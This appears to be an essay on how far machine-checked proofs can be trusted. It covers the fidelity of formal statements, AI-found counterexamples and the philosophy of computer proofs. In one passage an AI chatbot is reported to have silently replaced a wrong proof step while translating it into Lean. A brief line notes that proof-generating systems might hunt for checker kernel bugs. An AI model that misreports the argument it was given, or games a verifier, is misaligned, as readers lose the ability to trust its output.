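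By their account, the critic doubted that the lemmas used to prove the ICC condition apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. They conclude that nobody could settle this by reading the statement alone. But the statement includes the ICC condition, and they agree that its definition is standard. If a lemma did not apply, the kernel should have rejected the proof. So unless the kernel wrongly accepted it, the groups can fail the condition only if some definition in the statement is wrong, and a reader can check that. The critic also claimed to have formalized the objections in Lean. If Lean's logic is consistent, valid Lean proofs cannot contradict each other, so if the critic's proofs and OpenAI's are all valid, the critic's must be about something other than OpenAI's theorem.

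Kallel and El Louadi also raise a better question, about the definition of property (T). Lean sorts types into levels called universes. OpenAI's definition considers only spaces in the same universe as the group, so in principle a group could satisfy it but fail the usual definition because of a space in a higher universe. This can't happen to a countable group, because a vector and all the positions to which the group moves it lie in a subspace that has a copy in the lowest universe. In *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Weisstein describes OpenAI's groups as finitely generated, which makes them countable.

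Whether OpenAI's statement is right matters much less now that there are other counterexamples. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a written proof for a different pair of groups, found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement.

Both constructions combine a commutative group D with a group H that acts on it. The resulting algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space derived from D, but not on how those points add together. Two different combined groups can therefore have the same algebra if H moves the points of their spaces in the same way, even though the points add differently. In OpenAI's basic pair, D contains elements of order four in one group but not in the other. Zhou keeps D and H the same and changes only how H acts.

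Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions. A paper hosted by Anthropic, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another pair, and Weisstein's encyclopedia entry records the conjecture as disproved. The evidence against the conjecture is now strong. Zhou's paper can't show that OpenAI's formal definitions are right, but it makes a serious mistake in them less likely because it shows that the same method works.

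### The regress argument

Kallel and El Louadi use the dispute to support a general argument that they trace to the philosopher James Fetzer. In 1988, Fetzer argued that a formal proof can relate a computer program to a formal specification but cannot show how a physical machine will behave, because the machine is not a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi apply the same reasoning to mathematical questions.

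To check that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, a machine needs a formal version of Q, S′, and someone then has to show that S′ matches Q. Checking that by machine would require another formal version of Q, and so on, so at some point a person has to judge whether a formal statement means the same as the question.

The argument is sound, but it proves only that a person has to make the last judgement, not that the judgement is difficult or unreliable. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the judgement takes a minute. The same problem arises outside formal proofs. A student who reads a theorem in a textbook also has to judge whether she understands its words as the author did, and no further text can do this for her. She can check this by working through examples and using the theorem. As with Hume's series of doubts, the regress rules out a final proof that a statement has been understood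 correctly, but there can still be a great deal of evidence that it has.

Kallel and El Louadi's practical worry is that formal proofs are now easy to produce, while expert readers are as scarce as ever. How serious this is depends on how much of the evidence that a formal statement says what people think it says can be gathered without an expert reading every line.

### Testing definitions

One way to test a formal definition is to try it on cases with known answers. Trying to prove that 2 is prime would have exposed the mistaken definition in the Isabelle proof at once. A formal definition of ICC should fail for the integers under addition, because each conjugacy class in a commutative group has only one element. A formal definition of property (T) should also fail for the integers but hold for every finite group.

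Whether testing a definition reveals a mistake depends on which cases are tried. For example, a definition that calls a number prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself gives the right answer for every number from 2 upwards, but wrongly counts 1 as a prime. Sidharth Hariharan, one of the leaders of a project to formalize a theorem about sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that this kind of testing is "certainly not foolproof". He wrote that some mistakes stay hidden until someone tries "something very bizarre or very deep".

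People test the definitions in a shared library much more thoroughly, because they use them to prove many theorems. If a definition counted 1 as a prime, it would still be true that there are infinitely many primes. But unique factorization would be false, since 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and nobody could complete a proof of it. A definition that thousands of theorems depend on has therefore passed many unintended tests.

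Using a library also leaves less to read. In the essay *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes receiving a 12-page paper containing an AI-generated counterexample. He refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and was 1,076 lines long. In under five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it expressed the intended claim and that the proof compiled. The classification of finite simple groups needs far more work, mainly because the library doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions.

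Even a correct library definition can surprise a reader. Mathlib's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A statement about "the smallest number with this property" may therefore be true in Lean even if no number has the property.

A second formal version by someone else provides another test. Suppose that two people each have a 5% chance of misstating a theorem, their mistakes are independent, and two wrong versions are equivalent to each other one time in five. If their versions turn out to be equivalent, the chance that both are wrong is

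(0.05² × 0.2) / (0.95² + 0.05² × 0.2) ≈ 0.00055

or about one in 1,800. If both people fall into the same trap one time in 100, for instance because they forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0, the doubt that remains is about 1%. The regress argument is right that S′ needs a human judgement too, but the comparison still adds evidence because the two people would have to make matching mistakes.

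A useful comparison of two formal versions of a theorem looks at their definitions. If both versions have already been proved, a proof that they are equivalent adds nothing, because any two proved statements imply each other. For the classification, someone could prove in Lean that each sporadic group in Axiom's version has the same structure as an independently defined one. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn 2026) already constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each has and that each is simple. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn 2019) states the whole classification in an older version of Lean, without proofs, and defines most of the sporadic groups by generators and equations.

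### A successful proof as evidence

Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that it formalized the statement correctly. If Axiom had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would normally be missing from the list. That group would be a counterexample, so nobody could have proved the statement.

This test catches mistakes that make a statement false, but not mistakes that make it weaker. If the list contained an extra group that isn't simple, "every finite simple group is on the list" would still be true. Höhn's proofs of simplicity would rule out that mistake for 15 of the groups if someone matched the two sets of definitions. A definition of "simple group" that left out some simple groups would also make the theorem easier to prove. The length of Axiom's proof suggests the theorem did not become trivial but is not conclusive, since the Isabelle proof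 about nonexistent primes also went through the full argument.

How much a successful proof adds depends on how hard the correct statement is to prove. Suppose that 10% of formal statements contain a mistake, and that half of these mistakes make the statement false while the other half make it easy. If the theorem is well established and a correct statement of it can always be proved, a successful proof lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to

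0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 5.3%

Now suppose that the theorem is an open problem, and that an AI system would prove a correct statement of it only 20% of the time but would always prove the easy one. After a successful proof, the chance of a mistake is

0.05 / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05) ≈ 22%

so success has more than doubled the doubt. Buzzard's point is therefore much stronger for the classification, which mathematicians already accepted, than for a sudden solution to a famous problem. In the second case, readers should examine the statement more carefully because the proof succeeded.

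### Whether the written proof is right as well

Mathematicians often want to know whether a particular argument works, not only whether its conclusion is true. DeDeo and Duede hold that a formal proof corresponds to a written one only if it meets two conditions. The representation condition is that the formal statement adequately expresses the theorem. The tracking condition is that the steps of the written argument match steps or groups of steps in the formal proof. The Isabelle proof of quadratic reciprocity met the tracking condition but failed the representation condition.

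AI translation often fails the tracking condition instead. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof that used the factors (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof, but the original argument was still wrong. Revising a translation until Lean accepts it encourages an AI system to replace a faulty step with a better one.

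Bastounis and colleagues found a similar gap in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to the announcement, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, an internal model found the proof and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. Scientific American reported that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

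Bastounis and colleagues identify two places where the Lean proof differs from the written one. The first is an estimate of the solution to a simpler equation. OpenAI's paper bounds the solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs m + 5. The written estimate looks sound. It splits the input into waves of frequency k, whose sizes shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies them by |k|^m, and solving the equation adds one more power of |k|, which leaves |k|^−3. The sum of these terms is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a ready-made lemma that sums |k|^−4 instead, so it needs one more derivative.

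The second difference is larger. One step in the written proof bounds the effect of pressure by a measure of the size of a velocity. The Lean proof uses a different method and gets a bound that also depends on how quickly the velocity varies in space. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare, so the Lean proof does not confirm the written step.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Scientific American's phrase is therefore reasonable if it refers to the theorem but too strong if it refers to OpenAI's paper. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas, because the formal proof could have succeeded even if an unchecked lemma were wrong.

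A formal proof can differ from the written one for good reason. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom's project found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the many results the classification relies on. The team used a different argument and published an explanation, so readers can learn something about both the theorem and the old proof.

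DeDeo and Duede suggest three kinds of evidence that a formal proof tracks a written one: the two have a similar structure, someone wrote the formal steps by following the written ones, and each proof helps to explain the other. Human formalizers usually provide the first two, because they work from a detailed plan of the original argument. They also break the argument into many small claims that readers can compare with the text. The written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture has 17 labelled results, while its Lean version has at least 910 declarations, each with its own statement. When an AI system writes the formal proof, readers know less about where each step came from.

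In February 2026, AI tools from the company Math, Inc. completed a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem about sphere packing in eight dimensions. Jeremy Avigad called the result, on its own, "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The people who began the project had wanted to understand the argument better and build libraries for later work. Avigad's judgement is harsh, since the proof removed some remaining doubt, however small, but it is fair in that confirming a well-checked theorem again adds little.

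### An undecidability result

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their main example is a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with whole-number coefficients, in such a way that a computer could generate the list. For one of them, pₑ, the textbook defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which

pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

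has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The remark is elementary algebra if rₑ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so neither nₑ nor rₑ exists. For example, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A careless translation into Lean still compiles, because Mathlib defines the smallest member of an empty set as 0. This gives rₑ = 1, and the remark becomes 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true but is not the textbook's claim.

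On their view, a faithful translator must recognise such cases and refuse to translate them. They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial on a suitable list with nine or more unknowns. The proof builds on the negative solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions. Their result holds even for a program that could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding which programs eventually stop. In a more general version, faithful translation lies above every level of a standard scale of difficulty.

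The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer in every case, but someone may still find the answer in a particular case, as the example of x₁ + x₂ − n shows. Similarly, nobody can write a program that decides, for every possible program, whether it stops, but programmers often prove that a particular one does.

A translator can also avoid deciding whether nₑ exists by writing "if nₑ exists, then (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1", which is true either way and states the textbook's hidden assumption. Whether that assumption holds depends on the polynomial, and a mathematician reading the textbook would face the same question. The undecidability result is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a fully automatic translator that is always faithful, but not a reason to doubt a careful reading of the 223 lines in OpenAI's statement about Connes's conjecture.

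## Whether relying on computers or on experience makes a theorem empirical knowledge

Much of the evidence for machine-checked theorems is ordinary observation. People run the software on several computers, search it for bugs and test the definitions. Since 1979 philosophers have disagreed about whether someone who believes a theorem on such evidence can know it a priori, or only empirically, as people know the boiling point of water. The dispute began with Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem.

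### A proof that nobody could read

Like Kempe in 1879, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. The smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one configuration on the list. But it could not contain any of them, because for each one there is a way to shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and use the result to colour the original with four. This contradiction means that no map needs five colours.

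Kempe thought that four configurations were enough. Appel and Haken needed 1,834, according to Duede and Davey (2025) in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They proved largely by hand that the list was complete, and used a computer to show that the smallest counterexample to the four-colour theorem could not contain any configuration on it. Buechner (2017) reports in *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* that checking one kind of configuration took a million steps. A person doing one step a second for eight hours a day would need about five weeks, and would make about a hundred slips at a rate of one in every 10,000 steps.

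Daniel Cohen complained in 1991 that the computer's whole output in the proof of the four colour theorem was "a sequence of yeses", which gave nobody any insight into why four colours suffice. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's account of a talk at Berkeley in 1977, where listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. The younger listeners' doubt had some basis, because in the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the part that people had worked out by hand. Appel and Haken corrected it.

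In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole four-color theorem in Coq. In *Formal Proof*, he saw "a hint of defeat" in the 1976 result because Appel and Haken had left the proof to a computer. His own proof required trust in Coq's kernel instead of their special-purpose programs, but nobody could read through the full derivation either.

### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could accept the theorem only if they admitted that they had learned it in a new way. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, which amounts to this:

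1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, can be put into a formal system and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four colour theorem, because checking the computer's part by hand would take more than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians therefore believe this part because they trust the computer, and their trust rests on experience of how computers and programs behave.
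4. A belief that rests on such experience is empirical.

Conclusion: people know the four colour theorem only empirically, and it is the first theorem of which this is true.

Tymoczko thought that running the program was a kind of experiment. If so, mathematicians would have to give up or modify four common beliefs: that they know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than any result in natural science.

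The argument depends on what it means to survey a proof. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes means taking in the whole proof at a glance and sometimes checking it step by step. Nobody takes in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at a glance, so in the first sense the four colour theorem is not the only theorem whose proof can't be surveyed. Tymoczko therefore needs the step-by-step sense.

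### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

In 1980 Paul Teller replied that people survey a proof to check it, and that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complicated for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one that no mathematician can follow. Worries about mistakes are about whether the proof is correct, and they give no reason to change the meaning of "proof".

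Buechner calls this dispute a stalemate because philosophers have no agreed way to tell the essential features of a concept from the accidental ones. Teller's position is more natural, though, since a manuscript that nobody has opened may contain a good proof. But his reply does not answer most of Tymoczko's argument. Even if the word "proof" keeps its old meaning, people still have to trust a machine to find out that this proof is correct.

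The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced just by considering each of its steps, without having to trust its author. Weatherall and Wolfson borrow this idea, which makes it easier to describe what mathematicians lost in 1976. Appel thought something almost as good was available, because a sceptic could read the program, type in the data and run the check on another computer. The remaining risk was that both people had misread the same entry, which he thought less worrying than the risks of doing such work by hand.

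### Trust in pencil and paper

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, who also replied in 1980, agreed with Tymoczko that trust in a calculation is partly empirical. But they argued that this had nothing to do with computers, since anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the person or machine doing it followed the procedure correctly.

Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1 is a surveyable proof by anyone's standard, yet checking it by hand relies on experience. One factor has nine digits and the other has twelve, so the multiplication takes 108 single-digit products and a long addition. Someone who finishes believes the result partly because her experience of doing arithmetic gives her reason to think she made no mistakes, such as copying a digit wrongly or misreading her own handwriting.

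Detlefsen and Luker presented this as a dilemma. Either Tymoczko's reasoning about the computer is wrong and he has no argument, or it is right and applies to every proof that contains a calculation, in which case mathematicians have had empirical proofs for centuries. They did not object to the second possibility.

The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-color theorem only empirically, but he did not share Tymoczko's low opinion of such knowledge. Prawitz observed that a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a mathematician's. Whether a belief is empirical therefore doesn't determine how much confidence it deserves.

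### Kripke's prime number

In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke had described a case in which a computer reports that a certain large number is prime, and nobody has proved this or done the calculation. He said that people who believe the report rely on what they know about the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, so their evidence is empirical. But someone who did the calculation herself might know the same fact a priori.

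Kripke's example shows that "a priori" and "empirical" describe how a particular person knows a fact, not the fact itself. One person can know a priori that 53 is prime, by doing the four divisions that prove it, while another knows it empirically, by looking it up. Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people reach them. This is reasonable if it means that a mind with enough time and memory could work them out, but that leaves open how Appel and Haken knew their theorem.

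Kripke's account of the evidence is less convincing, because most people who trust a pocket calculator know little about physics and nothing about how the calculator works. They may trust it because calculators have been right before, which is still an empirical reason. Tyler Burge proposed that they need no such reason.

### Burge on memory and machines

Burge's proposal grew out of an old problem about memory. Descartes noted that people cannot hold all the steps of a long deduction in mind at once, and only remember having gone through them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm concluded that the result of a long proof is not a priori knowledge, because the reasoner has to use premises about what she remembers, and those are ordinary facts about the past.

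Burge (1993) sided with Descartes in *Content preservation*. Suppose a mathematician pauses in the middle of a proof, wonders whether she has already proved a lemma, remembers that she has, and continues. Her next step follows from the lemma, not from "I remember proving the lemma", which is not part of the proof. Her memory has kept the lemma available, along with whatever justification she had for it. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's term for such a process, "purely preservative", meaning that it adds nothing to the subject matter or the justification.

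If relying on memory always required a premise about memory, all reasoning that takes time would need one. Adding the premise would not help, because a person has to remember "my memory is usually right" while she reasons from it. At some point she must rely on her memory without such a premise.

In 1998 Burge extended the idea to computers. He held that people are entitled to believe what a resource for reasoning presents to them unless they have grounds for doubt, and that a suitable computer is such a resource. On this view, seeing the output only gives access to the result. Burge concluded that someone can know a priori that Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem, even if she "cannot replicate the proof".

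Duede and Davey defend this view. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done themselves, only faster and without tiring, and they could in principle have said at any moment which case it was checking. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. Someone who trusts a thermometer, by contrast, is going beyond reasoning. Appel and Haken did test their program, but on this account the tests showed only that the machine could carry out their reasoning, and that reasoning was their ground for believing the theorem.

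### What a hallucination would undermine

In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) criticize Burge with a test that also applies to computers. A student grasps a proof of Pythagoras's theorem with the help of a diagram, then learns that she hallucinated the diagram. She is still justified in believing the theorem because she still understands the proof. Ben believes there is a stop sign on the corner because he thinks Mary told him so, then learns that he hallucinated the conversation. He no longer has any reason to believe in the stop sign, so hearing Mary was part of his justification.

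By this test, seeing a computer's output is also part of the justification, because a person who learns that she hallucinated the message "proof accepted" has no reason left to believe the theorem. Pencil marks are part of the justification in some cases but not in others. In a short proof, the reader could manage without them, as with the student's diagram. In Cole's multiplication, they are the only record of 108 products, and a person who learned that she had misread them would have to start again.

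Burge could answer that memory also fails the test, since a mathematician who finds out that she never proved the lemma loses her justification. That is true, but it groups long proofs with computer output without showing that knowledge from either is a priori.

Christensen and Kornblith also doubt that Burge can extend a priori knowledge to testimony and memory without extending it further. Ben can learn the time from Mary or from a clock. Either way he perceives a representation of the time and accepts it without conscious inference. If Mary's word gives him a priori knowledge, it seems that the clock does too, and that microscope images give it to biologists. Duede and Davey's requirement of transparency would exclude clocks and microscopes, because they do not carry out reasoning that their users could have done. But it would also exclude most mathematical colleagues, since nobody can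 say what step a colleague's brain has reached.

Memory raises a harder problem. Annie believes Pythagoras's theorem because she remembers it, but she has forgotten whether she once proved it or took a classmate's word. If her belief is a priori simply because she remembers it, so is her belief that George Washington was President, which she also remembers. If it depends on how she learned the theorem, two people could have the same thoughts, reasons and abilities, yet only one would believe the theorem a priori, because that person proved it twenty years ago. Christensen and Kornblith admit that some philosophers will accept this second result. They add that human memory reconstructs beliefs with the help of other beliefs, many of them empirical, rather than storing them like papers in a file.

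Buechner raises two more objections. The first is that Burge's view makes it too easy to be right by luck. If the theorem is true but the program is faulty, a person who trusts the output has a justified true belief but does not know the theorem. This is correct, but the problem is not specific to computers, because a careful reader who trusted Kempe's flawed proof in 1880 was in the same position.

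Buechner's other objection comes from an argument that Kripke based on Wittgenstein. A physical machine can break down, so its behaviour alone does not settle what it is supposed to compute. If a machine gives 8 for the input 2, it may be a squaring machine that has malfunctioned or a cubing machine that works. Buechner concludes that users have to decide what the machine computes before they can call it reliable. But brains break down too, as he says, so the argument applies to mental arithmetic as much as to computers.

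### If nearly all mathematics is empirical

Tymoczko's fourth premise would be simple to apply if any reliance on a fallible physical process made a belief empirical. Long proofs depend on memory and paper, and most published mathematics also depends on referees and on theorems the author has never checked. Even adding 2 and 3 takes a working brain, so by this criterion "2 + 3 = 5" would be as empirical as "water boils at 100 °C at sea level".

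Detlefsen and Luker would accept something close to this result. But it is better to treat the result as an objection to the criterion, because a process can make reasoning possible without being evidence for the conclusion. For example, a mathematician needs oxygen to think, but oxygen is not evidence for her theorem.

Philip Kitcher reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983). He held that a justification is a priori only if it would survive any experience the person might have. Someone who has followed a long proof would have to doubt it if several eminent mathematicians told her that it contained a mistake, so her justification is not a priori by this standard. Short proofs have much the same problem, since she might get evidence that somebody had drugged her. Critics of this requirement distinguish the experiences that support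 a belief from those that would undermine it. If nobody ever tells her that the proof contains a mistake, such testimony is not part of her reasons for believing the theorem.

Rejecting the criterion does not make all mathematical knowledge a priori. The hallucination test still shows that perception and memory provide part of the justification when people rely on long calculations, computer proofs or results they accept from others. Tymoczko was therefore largely right that knowledge of the four colour theorem is partly empirical, and Detlefsen and Luker were right that this was not new.

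Relying on computers or experience to check a proof does not imply that mathematics has empirical content. A chemist who watches water boil observes what her claim is about, but a mathematician who reruns a program observes a computer, and learns whether a person or machine has carried out the reasoning correctly. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, makes the distinction with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote. Extensive calculations had suggested that it was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. They left infinitely many cases untested, whereas Appel and Haken's program checked all of its finitely many cases.

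### AI systems that nobody understands

Burge's defence of computer proofs requires that people understand what the computer does. Duede and Davey argue that this rules out direct a priori knowledge from neural networks. People understand how a network is trained, but they generally cannot say how the trained network gets from a question to its answer.

Duede and Davey imagine a network that learns to tell graphs that need only four colours from those that need more. (A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a map becomes one if each country is a point.) The network makes no mistakes on graphs it has not seen before, and then classifies all of Appel and Haken's cases as four-colourable. This simplifies what the 1976 program did, but the simplification does not affect the conclusion. They say that the result would be only strong inductive evidence, based on the network's record.

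The evidence might not even be very strong. Suppose that the network had classified 10,000 test graphs without a mistake. As with a person who passes a calibration test of that length, its error rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,834 cases is

1 − 0.9997^1834 ≈ 0.42

or 42%, if the errors are independent, and a single mistake could hide a counterexample.

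Sometimes people can check a network's answer without understanding how the network found it. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In 2023 researchers used a language model to write programs that build cap sets, kept the programs that scored well and had the model improve on them. This produced a cap set of 512 strings of length 8, beating the previous record of 496. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check it. For any two strings, only one third string would spoil the set, so the obvious method is to go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third string is never in the set. Most people would hand that job to a short program, which raises the same question as Appel and Haken's proof, whether relying on a computer makes a theorem empirical knowledge.

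Duede and Davey's answer covers such cases and much longer proofs. If an opaque system writes its proof in a formal language, a transparent checker can go through it step by step, as a person would. People then get a priori knowledge from the checker, even if nobody could read the proof or understands how the system found it. The system's track record no longer matters, because a correct proof passes the check even if the system found it by a lucky guess.

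This is a good account of what a checker changes, but it applies only to people who understand the program. Appel and Haken understood theirs, but few of the people who cite a theorem because Lean accepted it could explain what Lean's kernel does. On Duede and Davey's terms, then, most of them rely on the word of people who can.

The entitlement also lapses when people have reason to think the checker is unreliable. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture gave them one in July 2026, and they always have one when a proof comes from a system that may search for faults in the kernel. Anyone who wants to rely on such a proof needs empirical evidence that the kernel is sound, such as failed searches for bugs and agreement between independent kernels.

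Someone also has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem, which the checker does not do. In a later paper, Simon DeDeo and Duede call the methods for settling this "quasi-empirical". Tests of the definitions give only inductive support for the match, so a person might know a priori that a string of symbols follows from Lean's axioms but have to rely on testing for the claim that the string states the four colour theorem. When the statement is short and the definitions are simple, reading it is no more empirical than reading a textbook.

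### Whether arithmetic answers to observation

Some philosophers hold that observation matters to the content of mathematics, not only to the checking of proofs. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that arithmetic consists of very general truths about physical collections. In his view, "three is two and one" states that people can separate a group of three objects into a pair and a single one. He thought people are so sure of this because they have seen it in every case since childhood.

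In 1884, Frege attacked Mill's view that arithmetic is empirical. He objected that if everything in the world were nailed down, nobody could separate objects, and on Mill's account 2 + 1 would not be 3. He also asked what anyone had observed that corresponds to a number like 777,864. His main complaint was that Mill confused arithmetic with its applications. For example, 50 millilitres of water mixed with 50 of alcohol make about 96 millilitres, because the molecules pack more closely. Chemists conclude that the volumes of these liquids do not add, rather than that 50 + 50 is 96.

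Yudkowsky gave a modern version of the empirical view in a 2007 essay, *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*. He says he would be convinced that 2 + 2 = 3 by the same kind of evidence that convinced him it was 4. He imagines putting two earplugs next to two others on his bedside table and finding three, though none has disappeared. This happens every time, and with other objects. When he pictures two Xs beside two more, he sees three, and getting four seems to require an extra X from nowhere. Calculators and books also give the answer as three.

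Frege's reply deals with the earplugs. If objects vanished whenever people put two pairs together, physicists would look for a law about vanishing objects, and 2 + 2 would still be 4. It would be very expensive to change the sum instead. The equations that define addition give

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

where S(k) is the number after k. If 2 + 2 were also 3, then 4 would equal 3. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number n gives n = 0, so every number would be zero. Nobody can revise one sum and leave the rest of arithmetic alone.

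The reply is less effective against the other half of Yudkowsky's story, in which he does the calculation in his head and gets 3. An observation about earplugs cannot correct a person's reasoning, but evidence that her reasoning is faulty can make her doubt any result, including 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he can conceive of a situation in which he would stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4, but not one in which it would be false. His example is therefore a good argument that beliefs about arithmetic are open to doubt, but it gives no reason to think that arithmetic is about earplugs.

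The American philosopher W. V. Quine held a subtler form of empiricism. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) he argued that experience tests people's beliefs as a whole, so when a prediction fails, they can choose which belief to give up. He thought no belief was immune to revision, and mentioned proposals to revise even a basic law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. On this view, people should believe mathematics because science cannot do without it. Quine therefore regarded the largest infinities, including inaccessible cardinals, as mathematical recreation. Christensen and Kornblith think their argument about memory supports his view that people cannot separate out beliefs that owe nothing to experience.

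Geometry is the best historical case for Quine. Many philosophers once held that Euclid's geometry was a priori knowledge of physical space. According to general relativity, which observation has confirmed many times, space near a massive body does not obey Euclid's axioms. Mathematicians kept Euclid's theorems, because they still follow from the axioms, but gave up the claim that the axioms describe space exactly. A follower of Quine can call this a revision of mathematics, and a follower of Frege can call it a discovery about where the mathematics applies.

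Arithmetic and calculus have not changed in this way. When Newton's theory of gravity failed to account for Mercury's orbit, physicists replaced the theory and kept the calculus in which he and his successors had expressed it. Quine could explain this by saying that people prefer the revision that disturbs their other beliefs least. But if they always choose that way, failed predictions never count against a theorem in practice. Heawood's map refuted Kempe's proof and Alpöge's three points refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and neither refutation required any measurement.

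## How mathematical confidence compares with scientific confidence

The argument from human error concludes that mathematicians gain confidence in their results as scientists do. This depends on whether mathematicians and scientists gather evidence, find mistakes and come to trust results in similar ways. Human error alone cannot establish that, because people also make mistakes in activities that are not sciences, such as accounting and chess.

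### Good reasons for false beliefs

Fallibilism is the view that a justification can be good and still lead to a false belief. De Toffoli illustrates it with someone who buys four oranges in the morning, eats none, and so has good reason to believe that there are four in the bowl, even if a friend has taken one. She holds that fallibilism applies to mathematics as well, because Voevodsky had good reasons for believing a theorem that turned out to be false.

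André Weil compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to climbing Everest, where a climber who stops 100 yards short has not climbed it. De Toffoli thinks a simulated climb is a better comparison, because a climber in a simulation can walk across a gorge without noticing it, while a real gorge would stop her. Wiles missed a gap in his 1993 proof in the same way, until someone else saw it.

Mathematicians are in a worse position than experimenters to notice their own mistakes. An experimenter who is sure of a theory can still discover a mistake when the apparatus fails, but a mathematician may not notice a flaw in a proof until another person or a proof assistant checks it.

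### Evidence from individual cases

Scientists accept a general law after testing some of its cases. In the essay *What Is Mathematical Truth?* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mathematicians can use a similar method, which he called quasi-empirical, with cases that come from calculation or proof instead of observation. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept well-tested statements as well as proved ones, and who give up a well-tested statement if it later fails.

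Human mathematicians also use such evidence to decide what to believe. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann called his hypothesis "very probable" and put aside the search for a proof after a few attempts (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A proof 167 years later showed that he was right.

Other well-supported conjectures were false. The Mertens conjecture concerns the whole numbers up to *n* that are not divisible by any square greater than 1. It says that the number of these with an even number of prime factors never differs from the number with an odd number by more than √*n*. By 1979 calculations had confirmed this up to 7.8 billion, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it fails for some larger number.

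Expert opinion without a proof has also been wrong. The number of steps the best method needs to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and computer scientists spent more than fifty years trying to find ω. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that ω is 2, which he did not share. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4.

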